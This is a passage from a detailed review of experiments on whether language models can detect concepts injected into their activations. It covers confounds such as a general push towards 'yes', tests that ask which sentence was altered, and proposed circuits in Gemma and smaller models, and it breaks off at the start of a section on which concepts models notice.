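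Some researchers inject at many layers instead of choosing one. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected at layers 26 to 53, the middle third, of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which have 80 layers each. This makes an experiment less likely to miss the useful layers altogether, but the results cannot show which of the layers mattered.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests 14 open models at the same seven relative depths, from about 14% to 100%, which makes the models easier to compare. The injections pushed the models towards "yes" on unrelated factual questions as well as on the detection question, and both effects rose and fell at the same depths. A peak in detection may therefore partly mark the layers where injections disturb any yes-or-no answer.

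Treating two thirds depth as a rule can lead to a misleading negative result. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, another LessWrong post, describes an attempt to repeat Lindsey's experiment at layer 84 of 126, chosen to match the depth that worked in Claude. None of 400 injection trials succeeded. At strengths below about 11, the text was coherent but did not mention the concept. At higher strengths, the model named the concept, but in incoherent text. Further tests at layers 70, 90 and 100 also failed. The author tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training at the scale of its largest models.

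All four layers lie more than halfway through Llama, while Lederman and Mahowald found that detection peaks at L30, in the first third. The post also used only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and a reduced-precision version of the model. Its author mentions both as possible reasons for the failure, but the choice of layers is at least as plausible an explanation. The result is good evidence that Claude's best depth does not carry over to Llama. Someone would have to repeat the test at Llama's early layers before the result could count as evidence about post-training.

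## Is it detection or a push towards answering yes?

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including the one about injected thoughts. If so, the best layer and strength would be those where this push is largest and the text is still coherent, and the model wouldn't have to detect anything. Such a push explains most of the yes answers in several small open models. In Claude Opus 4.1 and the largest open models, injections seldom change the answers to unrelated questions. But in Qwen3-235B, they do cause false yes answers to questions that resemble the one about injected thoughts.

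### How a uniform push can look like detection

Before writing each token, a model gives every candidate a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. For a yes-or-no question, the useful quantity is the gap between two logits:

g = logit(yes) − logit(no)

If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap. The probability is 50% when the gap is zero and close to 0% when the gap is strongly negative.

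Suppose an injection adds 5 to the gap, whatever the question. The numbers here are invented.

| Question | Gap before | Chance of "yes" before | Gap after | Chance of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −4 | 2% | +1 | 73% |
| Can humans breathe underwater? | −12 | 0.0006% | −7 | 0.09% |

The injection moved the gap between "yes" and "no" equally for two questions, whether the model detects an injected thought and whether humans can breathe underwater. After the injection, the model usually reports a thought but still almost never says that humans can breathe underwater, so counting only the answers would wrongly suggest that the injection affected just the first question.

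An injection could also make the model less sure of all its answers, which would shrink every gap towards zero. On questions the model normally answers "no", this would look the same as a push towards "yes". On questions it normally answers "yes", only the loss of confidence would produce more "no" answers.

### Small open models

The physicist Victor Godet raised the objection in *Introspection or confusion?* (2025). He asked Mistral Small (22 billion parameters) whether it detected an injected thought and, in separate trials, whether it believed that 1+1=3. For both questions, the gap between yes and no rose with injection strength, and it rose and fell at the same layers. At a strength of about 6, the model said yes to the injected thought and no to the false sum. A researcher who tried only that strength would have taken this for introspection. Godet saw the same effect in smaller Qwen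 and Llama models, and he attributes it to a loss of confidence.

A reader repeated the test on two Gemma 2 models, using vectors made with Lindsey's method. The gaps for the detection and control questions moved together for some concepts but not for others. In the 27-billion-parameter model, for example, the "logic" vector at strength 2 moved the answer to the detection question towards "yes", while the gap for the control question stayed below its starting value.

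Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) reported the closest match between the two kinds of question in *Detecting the Disturbance*, the revised version of their study of Llama 3.1 8B. They injected ten concepts at the tokens of one sentence, at eight layers and five strengths, and asked whether the model had detected a thought there. As a control, they made the same injections and asked factual questions with the answer "no". Across the 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts in the logit gaps for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. The gap shifted by an average of 0.01 logits less for the detection question than for the control questions, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

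With an injection at layer 0 and strength 5, the model scored 97.3% on detection. But Hahami and colleagues calculated that score after subtracting the model's normal preference for "no", a gap of −3.96. The injection raised the gap by 3.19, so on average the model still favoured "no". The same injection raised the gap on the factual questions by a similar amount, 3.22.

For injections at layer 8 and later, though, the average shift was slightly towards "no", again by the same amount for both kinds of question.

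*Introspection or entropy?* extends the comparison to 14 open models and finds more variety. The score is the shift on the detection question minus the shift on factual questions, so a model that detects injections should score well above zero. The average was +0.013, but Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Qwen-32B scored −2.83. With such a wide spread, we can infer little about any particular model from the average. The average also covers all seven layers and five strengths, including settings that may have been too weak or too disruptive for a given model.

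The post also tests reversed questions, such as whether this was a control trial or whether the Earth is round, where "yes" is the normal answer. Results for individual models were inconsistent, but across questions, injections tended to shrink large gaps between "yes" and "no" in either direction. This fits a loss of confidence better than a push towards "yes".

It also makes the score harder to interpret. If an injection shrinks every gap by the same proportion, a gap of −12 on a factual question should move three times as far as a gap of −4 on a detection question. A model whose gaps moved equally far on both would score zero, even though its detection gap had moved further than a loss of confidence would explain. A better test would compare each detection question with factual questions that start from the same gap.

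In a comment on the post, a member of the *Latent Introspection* team objected that the vector stays active while the model answers, which adds noise. In its own experiments, the team switches the vector off beforehand. But Hahami and colleagues had also restricted the injection to the earlier sentence, and still found a uniform push. Switching the vector off before the answer may reduce this push, but doesn't remove it from every model.

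### Unrelated questions in larger models

Lindsey tested for both a push towards "yes" and a loss of confidence. When he asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", injections did not make it answer "yes" more often. This rules out a push strong enough to change those answers, but not a smaller one, because Lindsey reports how often the model said "yes" and not how far the gap between "yes" and "no" moved. If that gap starts closer to zero for the detection question than for the unrelated questions, a small push could change only the answer about injected thoughts.

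Lederman and Mahowald repeated the control on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with a larger set of 20 questions. For each model they used the ten concepts it had detected most often, at 15 layers and five strengths, which gave 750 injection trials per question. The table shows a selection.

| Question | Qwen without injection | Qwen with injection | Llama without injection | Llama with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
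| Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | No | 0.4% yes | No | 0.0% yes |
| Do you get tired? | No | 1.5% yes | No | 0.0% yes |
| Do snakes have eyelids? | No | 2.9% yes | No | 11.2% yes |
| Do you have a special interest in fruits? | No | 22.7% yes | No | 0.7% yes |
| Can you remember our previous conversations? | Yes | 54.0% yes | No | 0.1% yes |
| Can diamonds be destroyed by ordinary household fires? | Yes | 51.5% yes | Yes | 30.1% yes |

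For each model, the rate of "yes" answers rose above 3% on only one of the questions it had answered "no". For Qwen, this was the question about fruit, which may be related to its tendency to guess "apple" when it reports a thought. The rates are averaged over all layers, so the effect could be stronger at a few of them.

The diamond question shows the opposite effect. Both models said yes to it without an injection, but only about half the time or less with an injection. Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a push towards "yes" would not have caused any drop.

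They also used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token, to see which answer the model was leaning towards before the last layer. In trials where the models denied having an injected thought, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as it was without an injection. On the unrelated questions, injections mostly left this ratio unchanged or lowered it.

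Godet had asked for this kind of comparison, using a continuous measure instead of counting answers. In these two models, the effect of injection clearly differs between the questions. However, the difference appears in the middle layers, and later layers suppress much of it. It shows that injections have a distinct effect on the detection question, but not that the model has identified an injection.

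### Questions that resemble the detection question

A question about snakes is very different from a prompt in which a researcher announces an experiment on the model's mind, and an injection might push the model towards answering yes only in the second kind of prompt. Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the structure of the experiment prompt, including the statement that half the trials are controls, and changed what they asked about.

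In one version, the researcher says they can give the model the sensation of having hands, and asks whether it has hands it can feel. With the injection at L30 and strength 6, Qwen said yes in 29% of trials. In another, the researcher asks whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said no without an injection, but with one at the same layer and strength, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers.

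Both rates are lower than those for injected thoughts, which were about 30% to 60% at these layers and strengths. Part of Qwen's detection rate may therefore come from the form of the prompt. We can't calculate how much by subtracting 16% or 29%, because the same push changes the answer to some questions more easily than others.

The cow question is the better measure of bias. A model that detected a disturbance in its activations might reasonably attribute it to the one change the researcher has mentioned and report hands. In the cow prompt, the researcher doesn't mention changing the model, so a disturbance is no reason to say yes.

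Lederman and Mahowald also showed the model a transcript of the detection experiment with another model and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that other model. They injected the concept into the model answering the question, which had no evidence about the other one. At many layers, it answered yes about the other model as often as about itself, so its reports about itself at those layers are poor evidence of introspection. In Qwen's early layers (L20 to L35), it answered yes clearly more often about itself, especially at strengths 5 and 6.

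In the earlier version of their paper, *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, they took this difference as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They have since lost confidence in that reading. The prompt about the other model was a single long message containing a transcript, whereas the standard prompt was a short conversation. When they asked the model about itself in the same long format, its detection rate in the early layers fell to about the level for the other model. The rate stayed low even when they asked the model to answer from its "current internals".

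They then wrote a short prompt about another model, which they called "Chat". Qwen said yes about Chat far more often than it had about the other model in the long prompt, though in many cases still less often than about itself. This is some evidence that the model distinguishes its own case, but much weaker evidence than the original comparison suggested. The reports are also fragile, since the model can fail to report an injection when the question follows a transcript, even if it often reports that injection when asked the same question in a short conversation.

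### Saying yes in order to mention the concept

A yes answer could also come from the concept itself. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), Morris and Plunkett describe a general problem with experiments that change a model's state and check whether its report changes too. The intervention may produce an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the state, which they call causal bypassing.

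Naming the injected concept is highly vulnerable to this problem, because the vector makes the model more likely to say that word. Morris and Plunkett originally thought detection avoided the problem, because they saw no way for a concept vector to directly make a model report an injection.

A reader named Derek pointed out how an injected concept could push a model towards answering yes. The analogy is a playwright who has bet $1,000 that they can work the word "aardvark" into a play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright has the patient say yes, because the patient can then describe an aardvark. Similarly, a vector that makes the model inclined to talk about oceans might lead it to say "yes" because that gives it an opening to talk about them. Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post that detection might not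 escape the problem after all.

Lindsey tested this by changing the end of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it doesn't detect a thought. The model can then mention oceans after either answer. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, close to the original 20%. Fifty trials are too few to rule out a moderate fall, but a push to answer yes in order to mention the concept clearly isn't the main cause of the yes answers.

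Macar and colleagues found a similar result in Qwen3-235B and Gemma3-27B, and added a harder test in which the prompt rewards detection but penalises any mention of a concept. Both models still detected injections at moderate rates without false positives. Answering yes in order to bring up the concept would be a poor strategy under those instructions. They also found no single "yes" direction inside Gemma that accounts for its reports.

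A comment on Morris and Plunkett's post proposes asking about a concept other than the injected one. *Introspection or entropy?* includes such a test, with a question about oceans while the vector for masquerades is active. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say yes when the question named the injected concept. This counts against the idea that models read the content of the injection. But a model could detect a disturbance without being able to identify it, so the result doesn't show whether models detect the injection or are only pushed towards answering "yes".

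### Asking where instead of whether

Researchers can avoid yes-or-no answers by asking the model which sentence received the injection. A general push towards "yes" wouldn't favour one sentence over another, and confusion alone would lead to random choices.

Godet tried this after his sceptical post, and the results changed his mind. In *Introspection via localization* (2025), he showed models five short sentences and injected a vector at the tokens of one of them. He wrote the start of the answer, including "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model only had to supply the sentence number. He then repeated the trial with the injection in each of the other sentences, so that a preference for any one sentence would not raise the score. Gemma3-27B was right 98% of the time at its best layer, although that figure is based on 50 answers.

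Hahami and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, the same model whose yes answers had shown no detection, with ten sentences. The model found the right sentence in 88% of trials at layer 2. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) later compared six models, and the smallest, with one billion parameters, did no better than chance.

| Study | Choices | Chance | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
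| *Introspection via localization* | 5 sentences | 20% | Gemma3-27B | 98% at the best layer |
| Hahami and colleagues | 10 sentences | 10% | Llama 3.1 8B | 88% at the best setting |
| Hahami and colleagues | 5 sentences | 20% | Llama 1B, 3B and 8B | at most 20%, about 65% and about 88% at the best settings |
| Zou and colleagues | 10 tokens or "none" | 10% | Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-3-12B | 54%, 44% and 66% on average |

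Results from only the best layers and strengths make the models look more accurate than they are across all settings. When Hahami and colleagues averaged over layers and strengths in a version with ten sentences, Llama 8B was right in 16.8% of trials and Llama 3B in 14.4%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

These results show that information about where an injection took place can affect the model's answer, but not that the model would notice the injection unprompted, because in the sentence tasks the model is told that there is one. Godet suggests that models may detect injections but be unwilling to say so. His task can't confirm this, because he writes the models' admission that there was an injection himself.

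When Godet instead asked which sentence the model preferred, its choices fell to chance, so the injection doesn't make the model choose the altered sentence whatever the question. But when a reader asked Qwen 2.5 14B about abstractness instead of injected thoughts, it chose the altered sentence at least as often. Many of Godet's vectors ran from a specific idea to a general one, such as from dog to animal, so they may have made the sentence seem more abstract. The model could then choose the sentence because of its apparent meaning, without representing anything about its own state.

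Zou and colleagues deal with some of these problems. Their models can answer "none", and they ran controls to check whether an odd word or any large disturbance would be enough to cause a report. When they replaced a token with the concept word itself and injected nothing, the models chose that position in at most about 11% of trials. With random vectors of the same length as the concept injections, accuracy was 0.8% in Qwen, 6.7% in Llama and 0% in Gemma. The models gave a position about as often as they did with no injection, so the size of the disturbance alone didn't cause the reports.

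However, the main accuracies come from favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary tests but did not select the random vectors this way, which exaggerates the contrast between the two. The injections were also very large, at three to six times the length of the residual stream at the chosen token. And the models did not always recognise when nothing had been injected. Without an injection, Llama correctly answered "none" in 97% of trials when the labels were letters in alphabetical order, but in only 13% when they were digits in random order.

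### Injections and unusual prompts

To test whether models only react to an irregularity, *Can LLMs Introspect?* adds trials without adding anything to the activations. In these trials, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which detected real injections with few false positives, often reported an injected thought here too. They still couldn't tell injection from manipulation through the text when both were listed as options. Llama tended to choose injection, and Qwen no intervention.

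An added vector can't have pushed the models towards "yes" in trials that had no vector. The mistakes fit a general sensitivity to anything unusual, as the study concludes. They also fit Derek's explanation, because a model told to relate everything to a concept has a reason to say that it detects a thought about that concept. A version of the experiment that gives the model another way to mention the concept, like Lindsey's, could distinguish between these explanations.

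### How much the wording matters

Macar and colleagues tested seven versions of the detection prompt, keeping the layer and strength fixed for each model.

| Prompt | What changes | Result in Qwen3-235B and Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Alternative | The model can discuss another concept if it detects nothing | Moderate detection, no false positives |
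| Sceptical | It gives the injection rate as 20% and asks for caution | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Anti-reward | It penalises mentioning any concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Structured | It requires a fixed answer format | Detection suppressed in Gemma but not in Qwen |
| Hints | It describes injections as strong associations | Less detection, more false positives |
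| Unprompted | It asks whether the model notices anything unusual, without mentioning injections | Less detection, more false positives |

They conclude that the ability is robust. The results support this for prompts that explain the experiment and ask directly about an injected thought, but not for vaguer questions, where false positives rise as detection falls.

Opus 4.1 shows a similar weakness. Lindsey asked it "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, and injections at the best layer raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials. Only two of the answers suggested introspection: one described architectural spaces during an injection of "amphitheaters", and the other mentioned memory during an injection of "memories". Lindsey thinks the original explanation prepares the model to detect injections. The remaining yes answers could also reflect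 a push towards "yes", since even without an injection the model is much closer to answering yes to this question than to the unrelated ones. *Latent Introspection* found that explaining to a model how introspection might work can have an even larger effect.

The format of the conversation also matters. Macar and colleagues gave Gemma the same content in six formats. Gemma detected fewer injections, but still had no false positives, when they removed the special chat formatting, left out the speakers' roles, or had the user answer instead of the assistant. It reported injections that hadn't happened when they turned the exchange into a dialogue between a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob, or asked for a story about an AI reporting its internal state. In a story, an AI that notices an injected thought may be a more likely character than one that notices nothing.

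## Why does detection depend on layer and strength?

In Gemma3-27B, certain features produce a default answer of "No" to the question about injected thoughts. The model can report an injection only if it is strong enough to suppress these features and is made at a layer before them. This explains why the model misses weak injections and those at late layers. It doesn't explain the failures at early layers or the breakdown at high strengths.

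Lindsey did not trace the mechanism in Claude. He thought it might be shallow and narrowly specialised, and that the model might detect only some property of the injected thought, such as its being unusual in context. Macar and colleagues give the most detailed account so far in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They studied Gemma mainly because tools for examining its internal features were already public.

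### The layer with the largest effect

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. To find out which parts of the model detection depends on, researchers swap the parts' outputs between trials. In ablation, as Macar and colleagues use the term, researchers run an injection trial but give one part the output it has without an injection. If detection falls, the model was relying on that part. In patching, they run a control trial but give the part its output from an injection trial. If the model now reports a thought, changing that part's output is enough to cause a report.

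When the researchers injected concepts at layer 37, ablating the MLP in layer 45 reduced the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, more than ablating any other MLP. It was also the only part that significantly raised detection when they patched it into control trials. Layer 45 again had the largest effect when they moved the injection to layer 29. The model therefore seems to respond to injections at the same layer, regardless of where they enter.

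Ablating the attention part of any one layer had little effect. Attention consists of many heads, each of which retrieves its own information. The researchers tested whether the output of each of the 50 heads with the largest estimated influence on the answer helped predict which concepts the model would detect. On average, these outputs didn't help, so no single head appears to be critical.

### Features that produce the "No"

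An MLP's output mixes many signals. Macar and colleagues used transcoders to separate them. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates an MLP and expresses its output as a sum of features. Each feature ideally responds to one recognisable pattern, such as words about geology. The transcoders have about 262,000 features per layer.

They scored each feature by how far it pushes the answer towards "yes":

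score = activation × (d · u)

Here d is the direction in which the feature changes the residual stream, and u is the direction that raises the logit for "yes" relative to the logit for "no". The researchers called the 200 features with the most negative scores "gates", which lie in layers 45 to 61. Many gates also respond in ordinary text just before a "no", and the top-ranked gate responds to phrases such as "say no" and "a resounding NO".

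Gates are features that promote the answer "No". They are active when nothing has been injected, and an injection suppresses them. Ablation here resets the gates to their uninjected level rather than switching them off, so the model reports fewer injections. In tests on 100 concepts, resetting up to 200 gates reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

Patching had the opposite effect. When the researchers gave the gates their injection-trial values on control trials, where nothing had been injected, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore cause a large part of the reports, but not all.

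The 200 features that push most strongly towards "yes" had no measurable effect in either test. An injection seems to work mainly by weakening the "No", and much less by strengthening a "Yes".

### Evidence carriers

Injections of very different concepts all suppress the gates, so something must convert many different vectors into the same effect. Macar and colleagues looked for features that become more active as injection strength grows and whose output suppresses the gates. They found hundreds of thousands, which they called evidence carriers. These are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection.

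Some carriers are specific to a topic. Injecting "granite" activates a feature for geological terms, and injecting "constellations" activates one for astronomy. Others, including features for interjections and informal transitions, respond to several unrelated concepts.

No small group of carriers has much effect, but resetting about 441,000 of them to their uninjected levels reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. These make up about 7% of the 6.3 million transcoder features in layers 38 to 61. The researchers selected them partly because their levels grow with the injection. Resetting them all therefore removes much of the injection's effect on the model, so some drop in detection was to be expected.

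Their measurements of the top gate are better evidence, and they show that the carriers suppress it. At strength 4, the gate's activation was about 1,700 to 2,300 across six example concepts. Resetting its carriers raised this to about 3,800 to 5,950. Resetting only the top 5% of carriers also raised it substantially, while resetting features with a weak estimated connection to the gate hardly changed it.

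However, patching all the carriers into control trials raised detection to only about 10.5%. If the carriers were the only route from the injection to the gates, patching them should have suppressed the gates and produced many more reports. Some of the signal probably travels through parts of the model that the selected features don't capture.

### The top gate from no injection to a strong one

The top gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activation falls as the experimenter adds more of a concept vector, and also when the experimenter subtracts the vector, which pushes the residual stream the opposite way. A graph of the gate's activation against injection strength, from strongly negative to strongly positive, looks like an upside-down V.

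The gate's activity peaks in the middle of the strength range because carriers suppress it on both sides. Some carriers become more active when the vector is added, and others when it is subtracted. The vector's direct effect on the gate could not produce this peak. A feature computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is too low. As the strength increases from negative to positive, the vector's direct contribution to that sum either keeps rising or keeps falling.

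A simple formula captures the shape:

A = max(0, A₀ − s|α|)

A is the gate's activation, A₀ is its activation without an injection, α is the injection strength, and s measures how strongly the carriers for that concept suppress the gate.

### What the circuit predicts

The gate's activation affects the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no", and so the chance of a "yes". In an example with invented numbers, the gap is +1 when the gate is inactive, and the gate lowers it by 7 logits when there is no injection. The table compares two concepts in this example, one whose carriers suppress the gate strongly (s = 1.5) and one whose carriers suppress it weakly (s = 0.5).

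| Strength | Gap, strong carriers | Chance of "yes" | Gap, weak carriers | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 2 | −3 | 5% | −5 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | −4 | 2% |
| 8 | +1 | 73% | −2 | 12% |

With strong carriers, doubling the strength from 2 to 4 makes detection ten times as likely, although the gate's activation falls steadily. This is the soft threshold one would expect from the circuit. The threshold differs for each concept, which fits the finding that no single strength separates detected concepts from missed ones.

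The circuit also suggests why late injections fail. An injection after layer 45 can't change the gates in layer 45, which include the most important one. Later injections reach even fewer gates, so detection should decline gradually towards layer 61. The concept can still affect which word the model writes. This would produce answers like Opus 4.1's about amphitheaters, although nobody has shown that Claude has the same circuit.

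Macar and colleagues tested some of these predictions more directly than others.

| Prediction | How far tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting the gates brings back the "No" | Directly | Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Adding or subtracting the same vector can cause a report | Directly | Both did for some vectors |
| Detection rises steeply beyond some strength | Partly | The rise was steep when vectors changed from a poorly detected type to a well detected type |
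| Detection declines when the injection comes too late to reach the gates | Partly | Detection peaked at middle layers and was lower at late ones |

For the third prediction, they started with the average vector of poorly detected concepts and moved it step by step towards the average vector of well detected ones. The detection rate followed an S-shaped curve and reached 50% slightly beyond the well detected average. Moving the vector this way changed its direction as well as its size, so this isn't a clean test of strength. A cleaner test would check whether each concept becomes detectable at the strength where its gates' activation falls below a common level. The top gate's activation alone would predict this poorly, since its correlation with detection is only −0.23.

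As described earlier, the layer results are limited because the concept vector changes along with the injection layer. Resetting the gates during injections at layers 45 to 60 would show more directly whether late injections fail because they miss the gates.

The circuit doesn't explain every dependence on layer and strength. In the worked example, the chance of a "yes" levels off at high strength, whereas real detection rates fall because the model can no longer write a coherent answer. An injection at a very early layer passes through all the carriers and gates, so the circuit alone doesn't explain why detection fails there. Early concept vectors may represent their concepts poorly, or the layers between the injection and the carriers may change the signal.

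### Is there a single "detection" direction?

A simpler explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model output "yes". Detection would then require no carriers or gates, and a concept's detection rate would depend only on how far its vector extends in that direction.

Macar and colleagues tested this by dividing the 500 concepts into 242 that Gemma detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. The line between the two groups' average vectors is the natural candidate for such a direction. They split each concept vector into its component along this line and the remainder, then swapped either the component or the remainder with that of a random concept from the other group.

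| Vector injected | Well detected concepts | Poorly detected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Component along the line swapped | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder swapped | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Swapping the component moved each group's detection rate roughly halfway to the other's, and so did swapping the remainder. If the line explained everything, the first swap would have exchanged the rates completely and the second would have changed nothing. The researchers repeated the test with the direction that best predicts detection rates statistically, and the remainder mattered more than the component.

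The second test used pairs of exactly opposite vectors. For two concepts such as bread and trumpets, the researchers injected "bread minus trumpets" in some trials and "trumpets minus bread" in others. If a vector caused a report by pointing towards a single "yes" direction, at most one vector in each pair should cause a report, because the other would point away from that direction. But both did in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of well detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of poorly detected ones. Lindsey had similarly found that subtracting concept vectors at strength 4 in Opus 4.1 was about as effective as adding them.

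These results rule out a single direction as the full explanation, though the swaps show that one direction has a large influence. They also fit the upside-down V, because a gate that falls on both sides allows reports from opposite vectors. The difference between the two groups of pairs suggests that the model has carriers for both sides of only some directions.

### A "yes" that doesn't reach the answer

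Lederman and Mahowald's logit-lens results, described earlier, suggest similar suppression in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When these models denied having an injected thought, the injection had often raised the probability of "yes" relative to "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers, but the late layers then reversed much of this increase. Lederman and Mahowald first measured this with Lindsey's 50 concepts, then confirmed it in Qwen with all 821 concepts at selected layers and strengths.

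A thousandfold increase can still leave "yes" very unlikely. If "yes" is a million times less likely than "no" without an injection, it is still a thousand times less likely after the increase. But the increase does show that an injection can affect how the model processes the question, even in trials that count as complete failures.

In Gemma, the gates could produce this pattern. A moderate injection would shift the middle layers towards "yes", but would leave the gates active enough that Gemma still answered "no". The concept "monuments", which Gemma never detected, suppressed the top gate less than well-detected concepts did. Lederman and Mahowald didn't look for gates in Qwen or Llama, so the late suppression there might have another cause, such as a trained habit of denying inner states.

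They also stopped the injection at the end of the user's question. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, so detection doesn't require the injection to continue while the model answers. This agrees with the Gemma experiments, in which Macar and colleagues changed the gates only at the last token before the answer and still removed most of the reports.

### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues found a mechanism made of attention heads in three smaller models. In their task, the model must say which of ten labelled words received an injection, or answer "none". They inject at a very early layer. Of the layers they tried, layer 3 worked best in Qwen3-4B, and layer 0 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-3-12B.

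They trained a selection procedure to find the 32 heads that together most influenced whether the model names a position at all, which they call gate heads. Resetting these heads to their outputs from trials without an injection made the models answer "none" far more often. Patching their outputs from injected trials into control trials made the models report injections that hadn't happened.

| Model | Layers of the gate heads | "None" on injection trials, before and after resetting | A position named on control trials, before and after patching |
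|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17–23 | 37.7% → 81.5% | 10.6% → 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13–16 | 25.3% → 60.7% | 37.2% → 69.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21–28 | 23.8% → 80.7% | 12.2% → 62.6% |

The reset almost completely removed the effect of the injection in Llama. Its rate of "none" answers after the reset looks low because it answers "none" in only 62.8% of control trials.

One or two heads in a slightly later layer, which Zou and colleagues call router heads, influence which position the model names. During an injection, the router heads attend more to the token just after the altered word. When the researchers forced them to attend to the token after a different word, the models most often named that word instead, although the effect was weaker in Gemma.

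To separate the two roles, the researchers patched into a control trial the gate-head outputs from an injection at one position and the router-head outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. In another test, the researchers reset the gate heads in injection trials but supplied injected outputs to the router heads. The models still answered "none" in 54% to 76% of trials, so location information was often not enough to produce a report. The two roles aren't fully separate, since resetting only the router heads also made "none" more common.

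### Do the two accounts fit together?

Both groups found that one part of the mechanism influences whether the model reports an injection, and that the content of the report depends largely on something else. But Macar and colleagues found that MLPs matter most and that no single attention head is critical, whereas Zou and colleagues found their mechanism in attention heads.

The difference in tasks could explain much of this. In the Gemma experiments, the injection continues up to the last token before the answer, so the MLPs at that position receive it directly. Zou and colleagues alter one earlier word, and only attention can carry information from there to the position where the model answers, so their task requires attention heads. They say they haven't studied how MLPs process the signal within a position.

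The findings about heads are also compatible. Macar and colleagues examined heads and attention layers one at a time, while the 32 gate heads in each smaller model are spread over four to eight layers and have a combined effect. A group of heads can matter even if removing any one of them makes little difference. This fits a separate analysis by Macar and colleagues, which suggests that attention in layers 39 and 61 helps pass on the signal.

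However, the gate heads may not work the same way as Gemma's gates, despite the shared name. Gemma's gates are features that promote "No" and become less active during an injection. The gate heads are defined only by their effect on reports, and nobody has shown that they work by suppressing such features. The heads could act earlier in the same process, since they are around the middle of each model, while Gemma3-27B's gates are in its last third. Testing this would require running both tasks on one model and checking whether resetting the gate heads also restores the MLP gates.

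Zou and colleagues also point out that a transcoder only approximates the model's computation, so its features may not match what the model does. Attention heads, by contrast, are parts of the model itself. However, they found their 32 heads by searching for the most effective set, and a different number would also have worked.

### Is it only anomaly detection?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* objects that models may only be reacting to an irregularity. The objection is based on the design of the usual experiment, in which "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so accurate answers can't show which of the two the model is responding to.

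The objection also applies to a model that never makes a mistake. Suppose an injection makes the residual stream vector longer, and a simple rule outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the length exceeds some limit. The altered state would cause accurate reports, but the rule would not represent the model's states as such. Using hidden states is not enough for introspection, because all of a model's computation uses them, including its judgement of whether a film review is positive. The paper therefore calls for evidence from models' internals that a separate process represents other internal states, and cites the work on Gemma as a first step.

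Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, as long as the report isn't a direct translation of the internal state into words. They cite the gate heads as evidence that it isn't. If the injection translated directly into a position label, supplying the location through the router heads should have been enough to produce that label, but it often wasn't when the gate heads were reset.

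They also cite a control in which random vectors caused no extra reports as evidence against a generic anomaly detector. This result rules out the simple rule about length in their models, but not a detector for unusual activity in directions the model already uses for concepts. Gemma's evidence carriers look much like such a detector.

Gemma's circuit also does not clearly meet the demand for a separate process. The carrier that responds to "granite" is a feature for geological terms, and the top gate is a feature for ordinary uses of "no". Neither is specific to the model's own states. When Macar and colleagues steered Gemma with the difference between the average vectors of well and poorly detected concepts, its answers to ordinary prompts became more assertive but did not express more surprise. When they used the corresponding difference in activations at layer 45, after the model had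 processed the injection, the answers also expressed more surprise. This suggests that the later layers add a signal of novelty that the concept vectors lack, which is still compatible with anomaly detection.

Measuring the gates could help show whether injections and odd prompts trigger the same process. Gemma3-27B also failed to tell the two apart in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, when it was prompted to be obsessed with a concept. If such prompts suppress the same gates through the same carriers, the circuit responds to irregularity from any source. If the gates stay active, the model's mistaken reports must have another cause, and the circuit would be more specific to injections than the model's answers suggest.

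## Which concepts are noticed and named?

Claude Opus 4.1 notices and names abstract nouns, such as "justice", more often than other kinds of words. Gemma3-27B does best with concrete, distinctive things such as garlic, and never reports some abstract concepts. Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B often report an injection but fail to identify the concept, and their most common wrong guess is "apple".

### Five kinds of word in Opus 4.1

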